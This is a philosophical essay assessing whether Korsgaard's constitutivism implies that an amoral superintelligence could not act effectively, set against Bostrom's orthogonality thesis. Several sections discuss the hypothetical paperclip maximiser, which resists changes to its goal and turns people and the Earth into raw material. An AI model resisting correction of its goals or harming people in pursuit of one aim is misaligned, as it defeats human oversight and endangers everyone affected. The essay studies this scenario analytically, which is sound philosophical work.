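# Does effective, unified agency require morality? Korsgaard's claim and the case of an amoral superintelligence

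## The claim, and why it matters for artificial agents

Constitutivism is the view that practical or moral requirements bind us because nobody can act, or be an agent, without meeting them at least to some degree. Its most prominent defender is the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, who draws on Plato and Immanuel Kant. She holds that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, and that only moral principles do this fully. Her claim bears on the old question of whether the wicked can prosper, and on the newer question of whether a superintelligent machine could pursue its goals well while giving morality no weight.

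### The band of thieves

The oldest version of the argument is in Book I of Plato's *Republic* (351b-352c), which Paul Shorey translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930). Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, tells Socrates that injustice on a large enough scale is stronger and freer than justice. He says people punish the petty thief but envy the tyrant who enslaves a city. Socrates asks whether a city, an army or a band of thieves could accomplish anything together if its members wronged one another. Thrasymachus grants that it could not, since injustice breeds hatred and faction while justice brings agreement. Socrates then suggests that injustice has the same effect within one person, and Thrasymachus, by now tired of the conversation, lets the point stand. Socrates concludes that the unjust man is at war with himself and cannot get anything done, and that people who are completely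 unjust are, in Shorey's English, "completely incapable of effective action".

Socrates answers the example of a successful gang by saying that thieves who carry out a robbery must have had some justice among them, or they would have robbed one another as well, so they are only half corrupt. This protects the claim from counterexamples, but it also makes every capable villain partly just, and we cannot use the claim to tell who will succeed until we know what justice in a soul consists in. The thieves also need justice only towards one another, not towards the householder they rob. In his notes, Shorey cites John Locke, who thought that robbers keep such rules merely as conveniences within their own communities. By analogy, a person would need good order among her own desires, but nothing yet follows about how she must treat anyone else.

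Korsgaard puts this argument at the centre of her reading of Plato in her 1999 article *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*. She finds nothing obviously wrong with it, except that it seems to contradict the facts, since we appear to see unjust people getting things done everywhere. She does not treat this as a refutation. In the dialogue, Plato's brothers, Glaucon and Adeimantus, are also dissatisfied, and they make Socrates go back and say what justice is and what it does in the soul. Korsgaard takes the same approach, and her answer combines Plato's picture of a well-governed soul with Kant's theory of the will.

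### Maxims, imperatives and constitutive standards

Suppose a woman on her way to work passes a bakery and smells fresh bread. The smell, and the pleasure she expects from the bread, is an incentive, meaning something that makes an act or an end attractive to her before she has decided anything. Korsgaard's main book on the subject, *Self-Constitution* (2009), describes what happens next as a proposal. The incentive gives rise to an inclination toward an end, having warm bread, and the woman reasons that she can achieve it by joining the queue. She now has a possible maxim, a principle of the form "I will do this act for the sake of that end". If pleasure were a law to her, Korsgaard writes, she would need to know nothing more and would act at once. Because her will is free, she also has to ask whether she can take this maxim as her own law.

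Kant's hypothetical imperative requires us to take the means to the ends we will. If the woman really wills to have the bread, she has to join the queue or find some other way of getting it. If she does nothing, she is only wishing. The categorical imperative, as Korsgaard uses the term, requires us to act only on maxims we can will as universal laws. At first this demands less than it may seem to. In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (2011), a review of Korsgaard's book, Michael Garnett explains that to will a maxim universally is to regard the act as worth doing for that end in all relevantly similar circumstances. The woman, for example, treats the bread as a reason to queue today and on any other morning like it.

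Korsgaard reserves the name "moral law" for a stronger requirement, that our maxims be ones every rational being could adopt at once while still cooperating successfully. If the woman pushes to the front to save time, she may be consistent, because she thinks pushing in is worthwhile whenever she is in a hurry and there is a queue. In the thin sense, she wills a universal law. But the customers could not all act on her maxim together, because if everybody pushed to the front, there would no longer be a queue.

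Many readers of Kant would say that she has already failed the categorical imperative. As Pauer-Studer (2017) describes Kant's test in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, a maxim fails if we cannot conceive of everyone holding it without contradiction, or if we could not rationally will to live in a world where everyone did. Korsgaard separates the thin requirement from the moral law, which makes her starting point easier to accept but means she needs a further argument to get from the first to the second.

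A "constitutive standard" is a standard that a thing must meet to some degree to be that kind of thing. In Korsgaard's example, the parts of a house work together to give shelter, so we judge a house by how well it does this. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house, but a heap of boards that keeps nothing out isn't a house. Samuel Kahn explains in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* that if giving shelter is constitutive of houses, nobody can try to build a house without trying to build something that shelters. It therefore makes little sense for a builder to ask why her house should keep out the rain. She can still ask why she should obey a local rule that all houses must be white, and the answer will have to come from something other than the idea of a house.

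Korsgaard thinks agency has constitutive standards, as a house has the standard of providing shelter. On Garnett's account of her analysis, to act is to constitute yourself as the cause of some end. Being a *cause* requires you to take suitable means, which gives the hypothetical imperative and a requirement she calls efficacy. The cause must also be *yourself* rather than a force at work in you, which gives the categorical imperative and a requirement she calls autonomy. ("Effective" has other senses too, and an agent might be effective in one but not another.) A builder can give up building, but nobody can give up acting, because choosing not to act is itself an action. This makes constitutivism attractive as an answer to the sceptic who asks why he should be moral. If Korsgaard is right, he has committed himself to the standard by doing anything at all.

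### The chain of argument

Her argument, with the supporting moves left out, has four steps.

1. Action needs an agent. A blush or a spasm happens in a person, but nobody is its author; an action is something we can attribute to the one who did it.
2. An agent needs unity. For the movement to be hers, it must come from her as a whole, and not from some force acting in her or on her.
3. Unity needs universal law. To be something over and above her incentives, and to choose among them, she must act on maxims she can will as universal laws.
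4. Universal law, fully worked out, is the moral law. The principle that unifies her completely is one that all rational beings could act on together.

Philosophers have challenged every link, though the links from agency to unity and from unity to law have the most intuitive support. Most people would accept that a sneeze is not an action, and many would accept that acting involves having reasons of some generality. Only the step to the moral law would turn a theory of action into a theory of right and wrong. That step is difficult because, as in the example of the thieves, a group can have order among its members without any concern for people outside it.

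According to Korsgaard, nobody can act at all without being just and following the categorical imperative. Taken literally, this would make wrongdoing impossible. She avoids that result by treating unity as a matter of degree, drawing on Plato's account of better and worse kinds of soul. On this view, as Pauer-Studer reports it, a bad action is defective in the way a leaking house is. It is still an action, but it does a poor job of making its agent a unified author.

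### Intelligence and final goals

Much of the writing on the risks of advanced AI rests on a claim that seems to conflict with Korsgaard's. Nick Bostrom (2012) called it the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also does not suggest that engineers would find it easy to give a powerful system whatever goal they liked.

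Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man will therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since such a man could still plan flawlessly. He argues similarly that even if every fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and be motivated by them, a system could have impeccable instrumental reasoning but lack whatever else full rationality requires. So Korsgaard's claim about rational agency and Bostrom's claim about intelligence could both be true, at least in principle.

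Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goals. He excludes goals too complex for any agent to use, and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence ("I want to be much less efficient!"), which he says make the thesis false if taken literally. By intelligence he means efficiency, the ability to achieve goals in varied situations, whatever the inner process.

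One of Armstrong's arguments starts from an imagined oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Its owners could connect it to an ordinary human-level AI with any goal. That AI would ask the oracle what each option leads to and pick the one that best serves its goal, so the pair together would be a superintelligence with that goal. The argument assumes that such an oracle is possible, but this is a modest assumption, because any superintelligence has to predict the results of its own actions. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must explain why the predictive skill would disappear when the goal changed. A follower of Korsgaard might reply that the pair is an excellent instrument but not a true agent. This does not affect Armstrong's thesis, which is only about whether the system gets results.

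The stock example of an amoral superintelligence is the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers might create it by mistake. It would resist any attempt to change its goal and would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It is an amoral agent, which means that it gives moral considerations no weight of their own. It does not hate people, and it may understand moral considerations thoroughly and use them, for instance to predict what its makers will object to.

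Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that understanding morality is no guarantee of acting morally. The orthogonality thesis concerns goals, and a machine could be the best in the world at working out what it morally ought to do, and at writing ethics papers, without any motive to do what it ought. Some philosophers hold that a person who sincerely judges an act to be right must be moved to do it. Dung replies that they would then have to say the machine makes no sincere moral judgements, but it would still go on making paperclips. He says it would count against the thesis to show that an agent must have certain final goals in order to have, or learn, certain problem-solving abilities.

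The dispute is still open. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the thesis cautiously, as the claim that skill at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee any particular final goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic, arguing that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a fair point about evolved creatures, but it is less clear that it applies to systems with a different history. Even for organisms, needing food and safety is very different from caring about others.

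### Forecast or verdict

Suppose all four of Korsgaard's steps are sound and apply to machines as well as people. The paperclip maximiser uses human beings as raw material, so it acts on a maxim that rational beings could not all act on together. It therefore falls short as an agent. This leaves open whether it would also make fewer paperclips.

Socrates was predicting that the thieves would fall out and the robbery would fail. If Korsgaard's conclusion is also a prediction, the machine's lack of moral unity ought to show in what it does, perhaps in plans dropped halfway or in parts of the system working against one another, and people who fear such a machine have a reason to worry less. But we can also use a constitutive standard only to evaluate a thing, without predicting how it will behave. A dam has a wall and no roof, which makes it hopeless as a house, but this doesn't mean it will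 let the water through. The paperclip maximiser might likewise be a defective agent, or in Korsgaard's sense no agent at all, and still convert the Earth. Garnett says that on her view the immoral agent fails by never having become a proper agent in the first place, not by choosing badly and then ceasing to exist. Her four steps do not by themselves settle how such a failure would affect the output of a paperclip factory.

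## Universal law: why acting might require a general principle

Korsgaard holds that a unified agent must act on maxims she can will as universal laws. Her main argument for this, in *Self-Constitution*, is that the alternative, which she calls particularistic willing, is impossible. Particularistic willing means willing a maxim for the case at hand and taking it to have no implications for any other case. If nobody can will in that way, she concludes, anybody who wills at all wills universally.

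### Stepping back from a desire

Korsgaard's Tanner Lectures, *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), start from the claim that human beings can attend to their own desires. A lower animal attends to the world and not to its own mental activity, so its desires are its will. The woman outside the bakery, by contrast, can notice that she wants bread and ask whether wanting it is a reason to join the queue. Korsgaard describes this as backing up from an impulse until it no longer dominates. While the woman is reflecting, she cannot commit herself without a reason.

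Pendlebury (2025) reports that several philosophers object to this picture because it makes my desires look like alien, brute impulses that have nothing to do with my own rational mind, though many of them doubt that Korsgaard means it that way. The objection bears on her argument because she needs a contrast between a person and the desires that push her, and that contrast is easier to draw if desires are alien forces than if they already belong to the person's own thinking.

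In the lectures, Korsgaard uses Kant's account of freedom to get from reflection to law. Nothing outside a free will determines what it does, and for Kant "outside" includes the person's own desires. But the will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws, so the will must have a law. Since this law can't be imposed from outside, the will has to adopt its own. The only constraint on its content is that it must be a law. The categorical imperative imposes the same constraint, since it requires only that we choose a maxim we can regard as a law. Korsgaard concludes that the categorical imperative simply describes what a free will does.

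A sceptic may ask why a free choice should resemble a law of nature in this respect, and why a person couldn't choose freely today without committing herself to anything tomorrow. Korsgaard answers with her argument against particularistic willing.

### The mere heap

Michael Garnett's *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* reconstructs the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The argument relies on the idea of identifying with something in oneself, which means regarding it as expressing oneself, so that its effects count as one's own doing.

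1. A being that identifies only with its incentives, and with no principle of choice, is not an agent. It is "a series, a mere heap, of unrelated impulses".
2. Someone who wills particularistically identifies only with her incentives.
3. Therefore, someone who wills particularistically is not an agent.

Korsgaard supports the first premise by describing a conflict of desires. Suppose the woman wants the bread and also wants to get to work on time, and she cannot do both. She has a principle that favours punctuality, so she walks on. To see the choice as hers, she has to see the principle as representing her. If she saw it as a third force in her that happened to strengthen the desire for punctuality, she would be a mere spectator to the conflict, and the result would not be her doing. Korsgaard grants that an observer may think the strongest desire has simply won. But she argues that the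 person deliberating cannot see it that way, because to that person it is as if something over and above the desires chooses between them.

The second premise depends on the particularistic willer acting on her present wish for bread without treating it as an instance of any kind of wish. If she told herself that she was acting on it because it was her strongest inclination, she would already have a principle, which she could apply to a different inclination tomorrow. In *Willing and Normativity*, a guest post on a philosophy blog, Smith (2005) points out that egoists also have a universal principle. A true particularist must act on each desire as it arises, without reflecting.

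Korsgaard therefore says that a particularistic willer would not be an agent at all, rather than a bad one, because nothing would distinguish the person from the impulses passing through her. If this is right, a person who acts must have willed her maxim as more than a response to the present moment.

### Universal, but open to revision

Korsgaard holds that a universal maxim can be as detailed as we like, so willing universally does not mean following rigid rules. Any difference between two situations that is relevant to the decision belongs in the maxim. If the woman buys bread on Saturdays and walks past on weekdays, she may be acting both times on the single maxim that bread is worth a wait when nobody expects her anywhere.

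She also doesn't need to foresee every complication. Korsgaard calls a maxim "provisionally universal" if we take it to cover every case of a certain kind unless there turns out to be a good reason why it should not. In one of her examples, a person's maxim is to become a doctor because she wants to be one. If everybody wanted to be a doctor and nobody wanted to do anything else, the economy would collapse and there would be no medical profession to join. Korsgaard does not conclude that becoming a doctor is wrong. Instead, the person should add the missing condition to her maxim, that society needs doctors.

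Someone who holds a merely general rule, by contrast, expects exceptions and does nothing about them. Korsgaard compares provisional universality to our everyday causal beliefs. We think that striking a match produces a flame, other things being equal. If a match fails to light, we assume that something made this case different, and we look for a gust of wind or some damp.

This leaves a gap in her argument. Markus Schlosser, in his *Review of Self-Constitution*, says it is unclear why the impossibility of particularistic willing should entail that willing is universal rather than merely general. People do seem to live by general rules. Someone who usually keeps her promises but occasionally breaks one without working out why is more than a heap of impulses.

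Kant may have accepted duties that hold only in general, at least when he listed them. In *Generating General Duties from the Universalizability Tests*, Samuel Kahn argues that Kant expected these duties to have exceptions and treated them rather like rough calculations. Kahn adds that the duties are conclusions of arguments, so if one fails, we should correct the premises and derive a new duty rather than patch the old one. But he also reports that Kant ultimately wanted exact laws, because people who hold merely general ones will make exceptions haphazardly.

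Korsgaard could use this reason. When the woman breaks a promise and cannot point to anything that made the case different, her rule does not explain what she did, and at that moment she looks a little like the particularistic willer. However, this counts against her agency only at that moment, not on all the other days, when she keeps her word because it is her rule to do so.

### Can a desire do the work of a principle?

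Garnett concentrates on the first premise. People have desires about their own desires. The woman might want to be moved by her wish to be punctual rather than her wish for bread. If she identifies with this higher-order desire, meaning that she regards it as expressing herself, she is not a spectator, even though she has used a desire where Korsgaard says she needs a principle. Korsgaard may think that desires start outside the self while principles belong to it from the beginning. Garnett replies that Korsgaard has given no reason for this difference at this stage.

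Schlosser raises a broader version of the same complaint. Followers of David Hume explain an action by the desires and beliefs that cause it. They would not accept that a person is passive whenever her desires settle what she does, because they think this is what acting is, provided the desires work in the right way. Schlosser says Korsgaard's talk of passive spectators begs the question against them. A commenter on Smith's post made a similar point more simply, asking why a person could not just *be* a collection of impulses, or something that includes one. Such a person might be fickle, but there would still be a person.

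Korsgaard's description of deliberation doesn't remove the difficulty. The woman cannot decide what to do by waiting to see which of her desires will win, but a Humean can accept this and add that her deliberating is one of the ways her desires come to move her.

Someone who identifies with a higher-order desire may have stopped reflecting too early. If she continued, she would notice that this desire is one more thing she finds in herself and have to ask whether to endorse it. But as Garnett observes, she can do the same with a principle. The punctual woman can come to see her commitment to punctuality as a force at work in her, perhaps left over from a strict school. She will then need a higher principle to decide whether to keep it, and she can question that one in the same way.

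Korsgaard answers that this regress stops if some principles are constitutive of taking control of our beliefs and actions, because we need no further principle to tell us to conform to those. Kahn discusses an earlier version of the idea, from her work on Kant, in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*. We ask a free agent why she adopted one principle and she cites a second, and for the second she cites a third. To stop, we need a principle about which it makes no sense to ask why a free person would choose it. Korsgaard proposes the requirement of universal law, since it only tells the agent to choose a law, and she was already doing that.

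This may be a good answer to the regress, but Garnett points out that it cannot help the argument against particularistic willing. That argument was meant to prove that conforming to principle is constitutive of action, so it cannot use that claim as a premise. He adds that most people escape endless reflection much more simply. When circumstances are pressing enough, they stop reflecting and act on something they identify with and have not yet stepped back from, which could equally be a principle or a desire.

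### Acting this once

Korsgaard might drop the contrast between principles and desires and claim only that an agent must identify with something general. Garnett tests this weaker claim on a case from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A mother concludes that the reasons favour giving up her child for adoption, but when the time comes to sign the papers, she cannot bring herself to do it. She has not changed her mind about the reasons. She acts on her inclination to keep this child, and on reflection she is inclined to act on that inclination. Her decision seems to express who she is as deeply as any decision could, and Garnett asks why we should deny that she is an agent.

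A footnote in *Self-Constitution* seems to address cases like this. Korsgaard imagines a particularistic willer who tries to keep himself distinct from his incentives by saying of each one in turn, "I am the one who acts on that incentive." She calls this "mental pointing". He cannot describe the incentive as being of any type, so by "that incentive" he can only mean the one he is acting on now. He is then thinking only that he is the one acting on the incentive he is acting on, and he learns nothing about himself from that.

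Garnett replies that a person can think in general terms without wanting anything general. The mother knows that hers is a desire to keep a child, and that other mothers have had the same desire. She wants this desire to move her now. She has no wish for it to move other mothers, or for a similar one to move her if she has another child. Garnett compares her to her own child, who knows that his blanket is a blanket but wants only that one, not even an exact copy. If this is right, the mother can say which incentive she is acting on, and the argument in the footnote does not apply to her.

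Another case comes from *Agency and Responsibility*, an essay on Korsgaard's theory. Mary cheats on her tax return to pay for an expensive medical treatment for her child. She fears being caught, so she decides to cheat only this once, not whenever she is in difficulty. According to the essay, Korsgaard must regard Mary as lacking self-control, although Mary seems fully in control of what she is doing.

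This case is weaker than the mother's because Mary's fear of discovery lets her state a general principle. If each fraud adds to the risk, a second one would not be relevantly similar to the first, and her maxim may be to cheat when the need is great and the risk is still small. It would be different if Mary expected the next occasion to match this one in every respect she cared about and still was not inclined to treat it the same way. We might then ask what she took her reason to be.

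Often, people have no view about the next occasion. In a comment on Smith's post, a reader described seeing a dessert at a party and going over to eat it without thinking about whether to include or exclude future desserts. A defender of Korsgaard could say that a commitment need not be conscious, and that the reader's would come out if someone asked him why he ate this dessert and not the next. That is plausible for desserts and most everyday actions, but less plausible for the mother, who might have no answer.

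The argument therefore seems strongest against a creature that only ever gives way to one unconnected impulse after another. It is much weaker against a person whose life is otherwise orderly but who once acts from an attachment she does not generalise. An agent may need general principles for most of its acts, but not for every one.

### What passes the test

Suppose Korsgaard is right that every action needs a maxim willed as a universal law. In *The Sources of Normativity* she says that this does not yet make anyone moral, because it leaves open the range of cases the law must cover. If a person's law is to act on the desire of the moment, she will behave like what Frankfurt calls a wanton, a creature with no view about which of its desires should move it. She is not actually a wanton, because she has adopted the principle of treating each passing desire as a reason. If her law covers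 the interests of her whole life, she will be some sort of egoist. Only a law that covers all rational beings would be the moral law. Korsgaard calls her argument formal and "in one sense empty", though she thinks it establishes that a reflective being must govern herself by some law.

Kahn thinks this concession costs her a good deal. If wantons and egoists already act on universal laws, then in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* he can say that the argument shows at most that agents always do act on such laws. It doesn't show that they ought to, at least in any sense that would let them fail. A builder learns nothing from a standard that every possible building meets. (Korsgaard's reply, that agents can be unified to a greater or lesser degree, requires a richer notion of unity than this argument supplies.)

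Korsgaard's own examples sometimes depend on more than the thin requirement. In the lectures she borrows Plato's case of a man who refuses to return a weapon. His maxim is good if he refuses because the owner has gone mad, and bad if he refuses because he wants the weapon for himself. Since the act is the same in both cases, she locates the difference in the form of the maxim, that is, in whether he can will it as a law. But a man could consistently hold that wanting a borrowed thing is always reason enough to keep it. He would then meet the thin requirement, as does the customer who pushes to the front of the queue.

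Korsgaard's later paper *How We Can Be Free* (2024) distinguishes two senses in which a principle can have the form of law. We are permitted to act on a principle that *could* be a law for all rational beings, and required to act on one that *must* be. She adds that the categorical imperative belongs to the logic of practical reason, as a way of recognising practical laws rather than really being one itself. This makes the requirement clearer, but both senses already refer to all rational beings. The argument against particularistic willing does not establish that scope, since it does not rule out egoism.

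### The paperclip maxim

We can now write the paperclip maximiser's policy as a maxim: "I will turn whatever matter I can reach into paperclips, for the sake of there being as many paperclips as possible." It has an act and an end, as a maxim should. The machine regards the act as worth doing for that end in all relevantly similar circumstances, on Earth or elsewhere, and will still do so in a thousand years.

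The maxim can also be provisionally universal. Suppose the nearest steel is in the machine's own power station. If the machine turned the station into paperclips, its factories would stop and it would end up with fewer paperclips. It had not thought of this case, so it revises its maxim to leave matter alone whenever doing so will yield more paperclips in the long run. The would-be doctor revised her maxim in the same way when she noticed that society might not need her. The machine's revision takes no account of anybody's needs, which the thin requirement allows.

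The machine is more than a heap of impulses, because it has a principle that decides between options such as building a second factory and running the first one faster. If it can identify with anything, it can identify with that principle.

A superintelligence that makes paperclips may never step back from its goal to ask whether more paperclips are a reason to do anything. It would then resemble Korsgaard's lower animal, whose desires are its will, and an argument about reflective beings would not apply to it. If it does reflect, it meets the requirement to act on a general principle. Either way, the argument gives it no reason to stop making paperclips.

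To fail the test, a machine would have to bend wire into paperclips at one moment and melt them down at the next, without following even the rule of acting on whichever signal was strongest. It would probably get very little done, so a capable agent plausibly needs a fairly stable general policy. Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing can show at most that such a policy is needed, and it sets no moral limit on what the policy is for.

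## How a soul can be unified well or badly

Egoists and people who follow every whim can also act on universal laws, so Korsgaard needs another way to show that a moral agent is better unified than they are. She uses Plato's comparison of a soul with a city. A city can have a working constitution and still be badly governed, and she thinks the same is true of a person.

### The constitutional model

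David Hume complained that philosophers like to describe a combat between reason and passion in which virtuous people side with reason. Korsgaard calls this the combat model in her 1999 article, published in Spanish as *Autoconstitución en la ética de Platón y Kant* (2022), and finds it hard to make sense of. If reason and passion are two forces and the stronger one wins, the person has not done anything. If the person instead chooses which to follow, we need to know who she is apart from both and on what principle she chooses. If she compares their merits and finds reason more reliable, she is already reasoning when she compares them. She has then sided with reason before choosing, and it is hard to see how she could ever choose passion.

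Korsgaard prefers a constitutional model, in which the parts of the soul do different jobs. Plato's ideal city has rulers who decide policy, auxiliaries (soldiers and police) who carry out the rulers' orders, and farmers, craftsmen and traders who meet the city's needs. The corresponding parts of the soul are reason, spirit and appetite. Spirit is the part of us that feels anger and indignation, often at our own appetites. On Korsgaard's reading, when we act deliberately, appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision.

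In the bakery example, appetite proposes joining the queue, reason agrees, and spirit keeps the woman there when it starts to rain. Reason and appetite both play a part even though they never disagree, because making a proposal is different from accepting it.

An act is the person's own when it comes out of this procedure. Korsgaard points out that if a Spartan attacks an Athenian, we don't conclude that Sparta has gone to war with Athens, unless he is a soldier acting on the orders of Sparta's rulers. The comparison also explains Plato's odd definition of justice as each part doing its own work and not meddling in that of the others. A president who starts a war without the consent of congress, where the constitution requires it, has taken over congress's job. Something similar happens when a person's appetite moves her to act before she has decided. Reason should rule because her constitution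 gives it that role, and she identifies with the whole constitution, not with reason alone.

Following a procedure doesn't guarantee a good result. If a jury acquits a man, the acquittal stands even when later evidence shows that he was guilty. Korsgaard argues that we accept such results because a group without a procedure cannot act together. A city therefore still acts, though badly, when its legislature follows the proper procedure and passes an unjust law.

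Plato may not have held quite this view of the soul. Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato's Republic*, argues that in Plato's account, appetite can also work out means to its ends. He compares this to ex-smokers who devise elaborate plans for getting cigarettes and feel drawn to take the first step, while still judging it best not to smoke. In Plato's story of Leontius, Leontius is disgusted by his own wish to stare at some corpses but finally runs up to look. On Bobonich's reading, Leontius acts against a judgement that he never gives up, and Plato's remarks on thirst suggest that people always act on their strongest desire.

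That is fairly close to the combat model. Korsgaard could be wrong about Plato and still be right about action, but the smokers are a problem for her account of action too. If an appetite can do its own planning, a creature might pursue an end skilfully without ever going through the procedure that would make the pursuit its own.

### The problem of bad action

On this account, the parts of an unjust soul have stopped doing their own jobs. Like a city in civil war, such a soul cannot act, although the factions within it can. It seems to follow that unjust people never really do anything, and that their apparent actions are only the effects of forces inside them. Korsgaard finds the same difficulty, called the problem of bad action, in Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, which appears to treat only moral action as free. If a thief's desires cause what he does, it is hard to see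 why we should hold him responsible.

Korsgaard takes the problem as a reason to accept the argument. She thinks there is only one activity, acting, and the unjust person does it badly, like a builder whose house leaks. If just and unjust action were separate activities, a person could ask why they should take up the just one. Korsgaard then has to explain what it means to do the single activity badly.

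Korsgaard takes part of her explanation from Kant's later work on religion, where he describes the bad person as governing himself by a principle of self-love. She illustrates this with Harriet, a woman modeled on a character in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet is a free citizen of a modern democracy and has a normal capacity for reflection. Before any important decision, she asks Emma what to do and then does it. Nobody forces her to, so in one sense she governs herself, but she does it by letting Emma govern her. In Korsgaard's view, a man who follows his inclinations without much thought lets them govern him in the same way.

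Harriet's case fits people who do wrong because they are afraid or unwilling to think, but it fits less well when the wrongdoer has thought hard. Korsgaard admits that Kant should have distinguished a person who acts on the desire of the moment from one who prudently seeks the greatest satisfaction over time. She turns to Plato because he draws this distinction and several others.

### Five ways to govern a soul

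Books VIII and IX of the *Republic* describe five kinds of constitution that a city or soul can have, from best to worst. In the aristocratic soul, reason rules for the good of the whole. This person considers an action just if it preserves and helps produce her inner harmony. Korsgaard says such a person stays unified in all circumstances. She may be miserable under torture, but she is still herself and still chooses what she does.

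Honour rules the timocratic soul. A timocratic person loves the outward beauty of goodness almost as if it were goodness itself, and she usually acts well because the honourable thing is usually also the right thing. But if she is fighting for her city and surrender becomes the best thing for it, she may be unable to surrender, even though she is fighting for the city's good. She stays unified as long as no such case arises.

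Prudence rules the oligarchic soul. An oligarchic person is careful with money and satisfies only her necessary or beneficial desires. She represses her taste for luxuries because they are unprofitable, not because she thinks they are bad. Plato compares this to the rich ruling a discontented working class, and says that such a person is in a way two people. Her self-control depends on not meeting a strong enough temptation, which can intensify the desires she has been repressing until they overpower her.

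The democratic soul treats all its desires as equal and acts on whichever comes next, as though choosing by lot. Korsgaard's example is a college student called Jeremy, who sits down one evening to study for an exam. He is too restless to concentrate, so he goes out for a walk. He passes a bookshop, and an enticing title draws him inside. Before he reaches the book he meets his friend Neil, who invites him to join some others for a beer at the bar next door. Jeremy decides he can have just one. While he is waiting for it, the noise gives him a headache, and he goes home without the beer, in too much pain to study. By the end of the evening he has finished nothing he started.

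Korsgaard writes that someone like Jeremy can be almost completely incapable of effective action. Another democratic person might live quite successfully because his desires happen to support one another. But this would be an accident, since he has no way of shaping his desires to fit together.

Garnett doubts that Jeremy's trouble is disunity. He argues in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* that Jeremy follows one principle all evening, which is to act on whatever he most wants at the time. When Jeremy goes for a walk, he no longer has the end of studying, so he isn't failing to take the means to his end. He lacks a firm commitment to any particular end. However, the aristocratic person will also abandon an end for good reason, for instance by breaking a promise in order to save the world. The tyrant has the firmest commitment of this kind, and Korsgaard ranks him below Jeremy.

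Garnett also retells the story with a wiser Jeremy. In this version, the book is a rare edition that he has long wanted to give his father, and he is in love with Neil. Each time he has to choose, he reflects on what matters most and chooses reasonably, but the headache still ruins his evening, so even virtuous people sometimes fail to get things done.

This is a good answer to the claim that one wasted evening reveals a badly governed soul. Over a term, though, we would expect the two students to fare differently. The wiser Jeremy can set aside the next morning for work and see Neil at the weekend, while the first Jeremy can only hope he will feel like studying. Korsgaard seems right that living by whim tends to make people ineffective. But the remedy is to rank one's aims and plan around them, and a prudent or obsessed person can do this as well as a just one.

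### The prudent egoist

Plato's oligarch loses her unity because she still has the desires she represses. Several people objected to Korsgaard that this would not happen to a rational egoist in the modern sense, who tries to satisfy her own interests as fully as she can. In a note to the 1999 article, Korsgaard grants that her own remarks suggest this too. Plato had mocked people who resist some pleasures only because they cannot resist others, such as someone who drinks moderately so that she will enjoy herself more in the long run. Korsgaard thinks that this imitation of virtue helps the oligarch stay unified, and that modern egoism closely resembles it.

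Korsgaard writes that if the objection is correct, a person could constitute herself by the egoistic principle. A full reply would have to examine whether there is a coherent principle of rational egoism, which she left for a separate paper, *The Myth of Egoism*.

The concession matters because an egoist of this kind is an amoral agent. If she is unified, unity does not require the moral law. The promised reply may have some force against human egoists, because their interests conflict and change, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to satisfy those interests as fully as possible. It would probably have less force against an agent whose goal is easy to measure. We can rank two possible futures by the number of paperclips without first deciding what anybody's interests are.

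Korsgaard also asks what is wrong with depending on luck, since an oligarch holds together most of the time and saves a lot of money. She answers that nobody can choose to be an oligarch. Suppose a just woman gives away a fugitive's hiding place under torture. She was committed to keeping the secret and understandably failed. But she could not have committed herself beforehand to being just unless someone tortured her, because that would not be a commitment to justice. Korsgaard thinks choosing to be an oligarch would similarly be a conditional commitment to one's own unity. If the person then fell apart, there would be nobody left to have kept the commitment.

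But the oligarch can commit herself to prudence unconditionally. If temptation one day overwhelms her, she has failed in the same way the just woman failed on the rack. Korsgaard would say that the just woman had a better principle. That may be so, but the argument about commitment was supposed to help show this, so it cannot assume it. The argument also does not apply to a soul that would stay unified.

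### The tyrant

In the tyrannical soul, which grows out of the chaos of a life like Jeremy's, everything else serves a single obsessive desire. Korsgaard says this soul's problem differs from that of the timocratic, oligarchic and democratic souls, because its unity is not contingent. Plato thought of tyranny as a kind of madness, and Korsgaard imagines the tyrant relating to his obsession as a psychotic relates to his delusion. He can and will organise everything else around it, but he loses his grip on reality. She calls this only a sketch, and says her argument will be incomplete until she has explained why a person cannot successfully integrate himself under such a principle.

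Of the five constitutions, a paperclip maximiser would have the tyrannical one. It doesn't love honour, so it would give up a factory without hesitation if that led to more paperclips. It has no taste for luxuries to suppress, and it doesn't get distracted. It judges every proposal by one standard and carries out the best. It may be even more unified than the human tyrant, who has to subdue his other desires, since a machine designed for one goal might have no others.

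The remaining charge against the tyrant is that he loses touch with the world. This is plausible for some people, such as a ruler so obsessed with keeping power that he sees plots everywhere. But an obsession is a desire, not a delusion, and a person can organise his life around what he wants while believing only what the evidence supports. The paperclip maximiser would have good reason to do so, since it would make fewer paperclips if it were wrong about where the steel is. Korsgaard's sketch does not settle the causal question of whether obsession distorts people's beliefs in practice.

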